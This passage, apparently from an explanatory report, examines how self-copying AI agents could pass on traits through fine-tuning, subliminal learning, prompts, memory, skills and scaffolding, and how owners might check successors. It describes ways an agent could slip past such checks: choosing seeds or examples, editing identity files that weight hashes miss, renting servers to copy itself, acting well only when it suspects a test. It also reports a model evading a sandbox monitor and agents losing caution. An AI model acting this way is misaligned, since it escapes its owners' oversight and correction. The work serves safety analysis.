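A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Checking the proof does not require repeating the calculation and often takes less than a second, but producing it takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of adapter training for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days to prove.

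*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. Its proofs fail if the trainer swaps in an unapproved example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. Proofs for complete networks have mostly covered much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014.

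Like FlashProve, these systems do not prove the exact calculation the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the GPU's actual arithmetic at randomly chosen points, and estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of training very large models. They have not built the system and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving only how well the finished model scores on a set of questions. The auditor chooses the questions after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof does not show what else was in the training data.

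| Method | Extra cost | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole run | About one more run | Any undeclared change to the weights | Expensive for large models |
| Spot-checking | A small share of the run, plus stored checkpoints | Changes in many segments | Often misses a single change |
| Proving every step | Up to about 1,000 times the training | Any departure from the declared steps | Slow, and uses different arithmetic |
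| Proving a test score | Minutes per test | False claims about the score | Does not cover the training |

When the successor is an adapter, repeating the training run is the best way for owners to check their own agents. The owner already has the weights and the data, so the secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof has little value, and a rerun takes far less computation than a proof. Proofs make more sense between parties who do not share their models, such as a company and a regulator.

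### What a matching rebuild proves

If the hashes match, the declared weights, data, program and settings are enough to produce the successor. No undeclared input changed the result, unless it also affected the rebuilder's equipment. Requiring a match closes the loophole of signing whatever an agent saves at the end of training.

A match does not show that the declared inputs are good. If the parent's weights contain a harmful habit, or the declared examples teach one, the rebuild will reproduce it exactly. Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit for OPEN-1B, noting that an audit does not remove a model's biases but does show which data they could have come from. The shop's owner can trace a habit back only as far as the model the shop downloaded, because the owner cannot repeat that model's training.

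A match also does not show that the agent ran the training only once. The random seed affects the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values, so different seeds give slightly different successors. An agent could train 1,000 successors with different seeds, keep the one most inclined to copy itself, and report its seed truthfully. If this inclination is normally distributed across seeds, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The owner can prevent this by choosing the seed after the agent has submitted everything else. But the agent could still try many sets of examples and submit the one whose successors copy themselves most, whatever the seed.

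## Traits inherited through approved fine-tuning

Suppose the shop's agent submits the year's customer emails, with its own replies, as training examples for a successor. The owner reads a sample, approves the examples, picks the random seed and has a second machine repeat the training. The two runs produce matching adapters, so the owner signs the result.

A byte comparison with the parent's adapter would show a mismatch whether or not the successor had picked up an unwanted habit. The other checks would all pass, even if the successor had learned to start copies sooner than its parent, because the owner approved the adapter with their key, the server loaded it, and the declared examples, seed and settings produce it exactly. The remaining safeguard is the owner's reading of the examples, but research since 2025 has found that training data can pass on traits a reader would not notice in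 it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they named subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. Researchers fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, on those sequences and ask it for its favorite animal.

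Fine-tuning can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, and the effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves. They had filtered out everything except numbers and separators, but the share of the trained model's answers that named wolves still rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

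A simplified calculation shows why the subject of the data matters so little. Let d be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this change shifts the model's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J records how far each output moves when each weight moves. A student that starts from the same original weights and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

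d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore tends to pull the student's weights the way the teacher's went, although this does not guarantee that a particular trait will show. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The argument depends on a shared starting point, because a different model has a different J.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used models with 160 million parameters to test how much the starting point matters. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much that probability rose among those students.

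| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start, but it is far weaker without one. An agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself always shares a start with that copy, which is the case in the top row.

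Reading individual examples would not have revealed the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared, and these still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another. At least in the first family, much of the signal was in the statistics of the whole dataset.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5%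 of prompts with female names and none with male names.

In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which hold more information than the finished text. The shop's successor would see only finished emails. A third experiment is closer to its situation because the student also learned only from finished text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

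#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of adapters. In their tests, it disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt changed. One model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under its training prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues found transfer with all the weights retrained, but in a much smaller model, so it remains unsettled whether the effect depends on adapters.

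This fragility gives the shop little protection, because its successor is an adapter that runs under the same system prompt every day, and both conditions favor transfer. Because the effect depends on the prompt, an owner who tests the successor under a different one may not see the trait.

#### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, asked how long a trait passed on through fine-tuning lasts in a lineage. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had that copy write the next set, and continued for ten generations in three separate lineages. The first models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their direct successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%.

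When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Yet the models' internal activations still showed the shift that the owl training had caused, on all 20 test questions. When the researchers added this leftover shift to the activations of the untouched original model, it began to mention owls, which showed that the behavioral test had missed a trait that was still present.

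The researchers chose two of the three lineages because most of the first model's output passed the filter, so typical lineages may lose the trait faster. However, the experiment did not reward models for loving owls. If a trait also made agents copy themselves more, selection could offset some of the loss.

#### Recovering the trait from the data

Some tools work better than reading the data. Hu and colleagues' program, SALVE, relies on the idea that the teacher's own prompt should explain its data better than any other prompt. SALVE first learns a string of artificial tokens that makes the original model likely to write the same data. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. The recovered prompt named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Of eight other methods, one named it in 7 of 20 attempts and the rest never did.

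An owner could run this on an agent's proposed examples before training. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from steering its activations rather than from a prompt, and a habit an agent acquired through earlier fine-tuning might be even harder to put into words.

### Narrow training that changes other behavior

Even readers who can see what is wrong with the examples may misjudge how broadly those examples will change a model's behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or arguing for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broad bad behavior emergent misalignment.

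Many kinds of fine-tuning data can cause misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The shop's emails would be mostly good, with perhaps a few bad replies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures by training GPT-4o on harmless chat mixed with insecure code. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

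GPT-4o fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, responded normally to the remark "Hey I feel bored on a road trip". When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on harmless data did not reliably help. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

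Suppose a few of the agent's replies misled customers so that the company could avoid paying refunds. By analogy, the successor might behave well on a general safety test but badly whenever an email mentioned a refund.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than early reports implied, and argues that some of it may come from surface features of the training data, such as response length, and from how researchers score the answers. This is a good reason to distrust precise rates, but it does not make the successor's behavior easier to predict from its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning gave some indication of how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. An owner might eventually use these activations to spot risky questions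 in advance.

### A persona that directed its own replication

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what the successor should learn, but a 2026 experiment let a model choose. The experiment concerned a persona (a consistent character that a model can adopt) taken from a system prompt that had circulated on Reddit. The prompt describes an "awakened" AI that exists to become something rather than to serve.

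The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to train its weights toward the persona. They then told this model what fine-tuning can do and asked what a successor should preserve. The model named topics to cover and behaviors to show, and warned against shallow displays of self-awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these answers into specifications and wrote the user's side of 50 conversations, while the persona wrote the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4o on only these 50 conversations.

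As a test of whether the weights had changed, each model rated seven descriptions of what it might be, including the persona, from −2 to +2. The preference score is the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. With no system prompt, unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the offspring +1.38, higher than the parent's +0.88. Training on the same 50 conversations barely affected a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score rose from +0.25 to +0.42. The weak result fits the pattern in subliminal learning, although these conversations discussed the persona openly, and Llama also had to learn from text in another model's style.

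In a further test, the original compared its own answer to each of 50 questions with one from another model and had to identify which was its own.

| The other model | Times the original picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| Offspring with the persona prompt | 29 of 50 |
| Offspring without the prompt | 49 of 50 |
| Llama offspring with the prompt | 26 of 50 |
| Unmodified GPT-4o with the prompt | 11 of 50 |

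Guessing would give about 25 of 50. The original model therefore could not reliably distinguish the prompted offspring's answers from its own, though 50 trials are too few to rule out a real difference (the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%). It correctly rejected the unprompted offspring's answers almost every time. But in 39 of 50 cases, it mistook the answers of a GPT-4o that had the prompt and no fine-tuning for its own. Much of the similarity therefore came from the prompt, which can be passed on without fine-tuning. The researchers had also rewritten the judging instructions after an earlier version favored exaggerated answers, and each preference score averages only four trials.

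The change in preference is the stronger evidence that the trait entered the weights. Producing this change took 50 conversations, few enough to read in an afternoon, and they are mostly philosophical talk that an owner might well approve. The method also uses far fewer resources than Hintze's teaching of an untrained network.

### Inheritance in public model families

Many fine-tuned lineages already exist. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, records the parent of many of its models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to study 1.86 million models. One family, descended from an IBM Granite model, had 147 members over five generations. The original had 18 children, and only two of them had children of their own.

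The study treats the license, languages, task and other labels in each model's public description as the model's genes. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs of models did, so these traits are partly inherited. They also changed quickly, with a child having a different license from its parent in 14.98% of cases and a different task in 23%. If each generation had the same 15% chance of a license change, about a fifth of lineages would still have their original license after ten generations.

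Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what random mutations should produce. Siblings were more alike because they tended to depart from their parent in the same direction. Licenses mostly moved from restrictive to permissive, and language coverage often narrowed from many languages to English. A single ordering of licenses accounted for 84% of all license changes.

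People wrote these labels, which are weak evidence of how the models behave. A license, for example, can change without any change in the weights. The study is still useful evidence that variation in real lineages can have a consistent direction, set by what developers and users want. Documentation also got shorter, with a child's description about half as long as its parent's. An owner who relies on these descriptions to trace a successor's ancestry would have less information with each generation.

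### How small permitted changes add up

Since a fine-tuned successor has to differ from its parent, an owner might set a tolerance. Suppose the owner measures how often an agent starts a copy when it doesn't need one, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and approves any successor within 0.01 of its parent. If every generation moves by the full tolerance t in the same direction, the change after n generations is

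nt = 100 × 0.01 = 1.0

so a lineage could go from never to always while each successor passed. If the steps are equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is

t√n = 0.01 × √100 = 0.1

Selection can make random changes from fine-tuning add up in one direction, as biased changes would. Suppose each parent has ten successors, each equally likely to step up or down, and the next generation descends from whichever copies itself most. The chance that at least one of the ten moved up is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. The lineage then climbs by almost 0.01 every generation and ends up near 1.0, even though no single fine-tuning run was biased.

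The remedy is to compare every successor with the original ancestor as well as with its parent. A limit of 0.05 from the ancestor applies equally to the fifth generation and the hundredth. This comparison also needs fewer trials, because the difference to detect is larger. For a rate near 50%, an owner would need about 20,000 trials of each model to detect a difference of 0.01 at two standard errors, but only about 800 to detect a difference of 0.05.

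The owner can also cap the number of generations. If each fine-tuning step can shift a measured trait by at most 0.01, a lineage of five generations cannot drift more than 0.05 on that measure, even if nobody compares the latest copy with the ancestor. A cap also limits drift in unmeasured traits, but only if each step changes those traits only slightly too.

#### Starting again from the ancestor

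A stricter rule is to train every successor from the ancestor's weights, so that only training examples pass from one generation to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this rule in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on the previous generation's output.

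When each round restarted from the initial model, traits mostly stayed level or faded. A trait grew markedly in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on documents. Strong growth usually made the writing worse, and in one run the responses became mostly repeated emojis.

Roe and colleagues got different results when they trained models to prefer the previous generation's answers over the initial model's and kept the weights from round to round. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, and often with little loss of coherence. Restarting from the initial model mostly prevented this. Preference training is a common way to improve models, and an owner who uses customers' ratings to update the shop's agent should restart from the ancestor each time.

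Restarting from the original model in every generation limits how much traits accumulate, but it does not stop models from inheriting them. Vo and colleagues restarted this way, and a preference for owls still lasted ten generations because each model wrote the next one's training examples. To prevent this, the owner has to get the examples from another source, such as replies written by staff.

### Testing how a successor behaves

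To compare a successor with its ancestor, the owner needs a way to measure their behavior. The owner could give both agents the same simulated backlog of 60, 80 or 100 emails and record when each asks for a copy. In other tests, the owner could give each agent a chance to edit its configuration file or choose training examples.

Domingues and colleagues built a more general test of this kind. It uses 3,202 questions to score eight behaviors separately, including deception and sycophancy, and compares each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single safety score could stay the same while one behavior replaced another.

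The shop could also adapt the control from their design. The owner would train a second successor on the same customer emails, but with replies that staff wrote. If only the successor trained on the agent's replies starts copies early, those replies are the likely cause. Both tests should use the system prompt the agent will have at work, and some questions should closely resemble the training emails, since the traits described above often appeared only under those conditions.

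Rare behavior is still easy to miss. If a successor misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 situations has a 37% chance of missing it. A fleet of these successors handling 10,000 emails a day would misbehave about ten times daily.

#### When the model suspects a test

Testing also assumes that an agent behaves the same way at work as in the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, reporting that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspecting a test doesn't mean faking good behavior, but 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

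Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out why it behaved well, but this too is getting harder. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Such a model could do a fair amount of planning without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

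Monitoring agents at work also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model can do when asked than of what it would do unprompted.

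Tests can select for agents that recognize them. Suppose some successors have a harmful habit, and 1% of those also behave well whenever they suspect a test. The test catches none of these test-recognizers and 90% of the other harmful successors. If the successors that pass produce the next generation and hand down both traits, test-recognizers make up 9% of the harmful agents after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. An owner can slow this down by testing with real emails from past weeks, which are harder to tell from ordinary work than invented scenarios are. When a successor fails, going back to the ancestor is safer than letting the same parent submit another attempt, because each attempt is another chance for a successor to pass for the wrong reason.

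## Inheritance through prompts, memory and scaffolding

The shop's agent can pass on a habit without training a successor. It can write the habit into a text file and copy the file, which leaves the weights as the owner approved them.

OpenClaw, an open-source program introduced in November 2025, turns a language model into an assistant that runs continuously on a computer and exchanges messages with its owner through apps such as WhatsApp. Anyone can download the program, and the model may run on an AI company's servers. The text specific to one agent takes up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would send the text in 0.04 seconds and the weights in a little over nine days.

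Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by researchers at Northeastern University, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describe the main files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, values and tone |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, such as when to speak and what to write down |
| MEMORY.md and daily notes | Facts, decisions and lessons from earlier sessions |
| TOOLS.md and skill folders | Notes on the local setup and instructions for particular tasks |
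| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for regular wake-ups when nobody has sent a message |

The model receives this text as part of its prompt, so editing a file can change how the agent behaves without any training. The agent can edit all of these files itself.

### One generation

Suppose the shop moves its email agent to OpenClaw and keeps version 7 of the model. During a busy week, the agent makes three changes to its folder:

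1. It adds a line to its identity file, SOUL.md: "Never keep a customer waiting if more help is available."
2. It stores a memory that a second copy cleared Monday's backlog by noon and that the owner was pleased.
3. It installs a tool, a short script that rents a server, sets up OpenClaw and copies the agent's folder across.

On Saturday the agent runs the script. The successor starts with the new rule, the memory of Monday and the script, although it has had no busy week of its own. It can add to all three before it makes the next copy.

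Every check on the weights passes. The fourteen files of version 7 match their signed hashes, and a confidential server could truthfully attest that it had loaded them. There is no training run to repeat because nobody trained anything. After a hundred such generations, the weights would still have the same hash, even if no line of the original folder remained.

### Why copies inherit acquired changes

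Most animals do not pass on what happens to them. In the 1880s the biologist August Weismann cut off the tails of mice for several generations, and every new litter still had tails. Animals make eggs and sperm from a separate line of cells, and changes to the rest of the body rarely reach the genes in those cells. (There are exceptions elsewhere in biology. Some bacteria store fragments of a virus's DNA after an infection, and their descendants inherit the immunity.)

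An OpenClaw agent acts on the same files that it updates as it learns, and it copies those files to a successor, so the successor inherits what the agent learned. Hintze's retrained networks were more like animals, because each inherited a program for learning its weights rather than the weights its parent had learned.

The full form of Price's equation has a second term for changes between parent and copy:

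change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average(relative fitness × change from parent to copy)

The earlier example assumed exact copying, so the second term was zero and selection alone lowered the average threshold for starting a copy from 90 emails to 80. If every parent also lowers its threshold by 5 before copying, the next generation averages 75. Even without selection, the average would fall by 5 per generation. Parents could easily change in the same direction like this, because agents that share a model and do similar work may well edit their files in similar ways.

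### System prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that differ only in their system prompts. The 20 agents all used the same unmodified model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 for each token they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program chose one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent.

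At the starting accuracy of 37%, an average agent in the market with fines lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. It needed 80% accuracy to break even. In a third condition, two agents chosen at random were replaced each round, so there was no selection. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
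|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents had no memory, no feedback and no information about the payment rules, so they could not have adapted on purpose. Charging for tokens nearly destroyed their accuracy, although the rules did not reward wrong answers. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", which saved tokens by suppressing the written working that the model needs to get such sums right. A company that kept whichever agents cost least to run could get a similar result without intending it.

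The rise in accuracy without selection could be chance, given only ten runs. It could also have happened because Claude's rewrites tend to make prompts more thorough, which would be an example of the second term in Price's equation.

A prompt file can be copied exactly, but in this experiment Claude reworded every prompt it passed on, and the behavior was still heritable. Almost any change broke Hintze's smallest program genome, whereas a model can follow the same instruction in many wordings. A lineage of prompts can therefore keep working with far more mutation per copy. The researchers' program did all the selecting and copying, so the experiment is good evidence that prompts can evolve under market pressure but provides little evidence about whether agents would start the process themselves.

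### Identity files

The identity file also becomes part of the prompt, but an OpenClaw agent can normally rewrite it. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see how much the file matters. One agent had the default settings, and each of the other twelve differed from it in one respect. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment.

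| What the researchers varied | Shortest average | Longest average |
|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 9 words | 261 words |
| Model | 96 words | 216 words |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 words | 93 words |

The tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely, so part of this range in length reflects how extreme the researchers made the identity files. An agent with a contrarian identity file also used phrases of disagreement about once every three sentences, three times the default agent's rate. Each setting had only one agent, so small differences are unreliable.

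Wilson and colleagues tried to stop the agents from editing their own identity files because of an earlier report that an agent with write access had drifted into hostile behavior. Their study therefore shows how strongly the file affects behavior, but not how the file changes over generations.

Accidental copying errors hardly matter for files this small. At an error rate of 10^-15 per bit, only about one copy in 2.5 billion of a 50-kilobyte folder would contain a flipped bit. Practically all variation comes from edits, which an agent's successors receive exactly.

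An agent can also shape another's identity without copying a folder. Bau Lab's agent Flux got its initial setup from a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than from a person.

### Memory

Memory changes faster than the identity file because the agent may add to its memory in every session. The files copy exactly, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that agents also condense their memory, usually when a user asks or when it no longer fits in the model's input. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summaries gradually drift from the original facts. If each summary kept 95% of the details, about 60% would remain after ten summaries and 8% after fifty. Summaries can also change the strength of a preference, so that "The owner was pleased with the extra copy on Monday" might become "the owner likes extra copies".

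#### Less caution after ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent practice on software tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

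In another of their experiments, a simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then became much less safe by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A successor copied in round 60 would have inherited this association, while one copied in round 50 would not.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that memories of entirely harmless tasks made all seven models they tested less safe. To check whether the longer prompt was the cause, they replaced the memories with the same amount of extra instructions. The table shows how often three of the models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

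| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible, not their length. Zhao and colleagues think this is because such memories describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

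An agent may also make more mistakes over time because its work becomes more sensitive. To rule this out, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave agents the same 20 tasks with different amounts of routine memory. They tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with up to four models each. In all seven combinations of platform and model, agents with more memory exposed passwords or other credentials more often, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in at most 10% of tasks (two of 20) on OpenClaw, but in 30% on SecLaw.

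These experiments followed individual agents, but a lineage that copies its memory accumulates it much as a single agent that runs indefinitely would. A tenth-generation agent may have been running for only an hour and still have ten generations' worth of notes. Starting each successor with an empty memory would prevent this, but it would also discard everything useful in the notes.

### Skills and tools

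Skills and tools give an agent new abilities without changing its weights. A skill is a folder containing instructions for a task and often code. Agents can write their own skills or download them, and according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, marketplaces offer over a million. Bau Lab's agents installed their own email software when they needed it. After a restart removed files their browser needed, they wrote a script to prevent this from happening again.

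A successor that receives its parent's tool folder gets exact copies of the tools. If it downloads them again, it may get newer versions. Unrelated agents can also install the same skill, much as bacteria of different species exchange genes for antibiotic resistance. A useful skill that also made agents copy themselves more often could therefore spread through many lineages at once.

Reusing a tool can pass on its flaws. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that called for a new tool, followed by a similar task where carelessness would be dangerous. For example, an agent might build a tool for unpacking archives and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In some of these cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

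The agents were even worse at spotting other people's malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. Asking it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

### Scaffolding code

An agent that can program can also rewrite the code around its model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a population of coding agents do this while the model's weights stayed frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

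1. A fixed program chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

The researchers ran this cycle 80 times, starting from one simple agent and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful mutations included a tool for editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and picked the best.

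Improvements also built on one another. Progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote all the modifications, whereas agents that inherited better code went on to make better changes. The best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their own parents, so its line would have ended early if the archive had kept only the top scorer.

The evolved code also worked with models that were not used during its evolution. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Replacing a lineage's model with a newly approved one may therefore leave most of the lineage's evolved traits in place.

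This evolution was closely supervised. The agents could not change how the program chose parents, and they worked in sandboxes with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior, but they warn that selection for test scores could amplify problems that the tests do not measure. Shao and colleagues observed a similar problem when another program optimized an agent's workflow for coding. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose one. It refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for the original, partly because the workflow tended to choose detailed answers, including harmful ones.

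*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its scaffolding, especially its tools, while working on a problem, so it can change several times within one generation.

### Choice of model

A single setting can determine which model an agent uses. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), OpenClaw lets an agent change the model for its own session and start other agents that keep running. If the agent writes its choice of model into a file that it copies to a successor, the successor inherits that choice exactly.

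An agent that switches between two approved models passes every weight check, because both sets of weights are genuine. The switch can still change how often the agent reproduces, as the gap between Qwen-2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the load-balancing test suggests. Selection can then act on the choice of model, as it does on approved versions.

### Text that spreads between agents

An agent's files can also change because of something another agent wrote. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that promote an idea and encourage any agent that adopts it to pass it on. Agents met in pairs to exchange messages and kept only their files between meetings, so a text could persist only if an agent saved it.

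The researchers evolved these texts by having a model write variants and keeping those that spread best. The ideas in some texts then survived a chain of ten meetings mostly intact. In other chains, agents reworded the idea or blended it with their own identity files until little of it remained, but new agents adopted the text just as often. Selecting texts for how well they preserved the idea tended to favor those that agents copied word for word. Hintze's replicators had also evolved to copy themselves more accurately.

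A text grows more common if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. If one meeting in five leads to adoption, each adopter has to meet more than five others on average for the text to spread.

In these experiments, harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and leading models were more resistant, with some exceptions. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore call the risk "real but currently limited". They created the first texts deliberately, so the experiments didn't measure how often such texts arise on their own. But once an agent saves one in its identity file or memory, every successor that receives the folder inherits it.

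### Personality self-replicators

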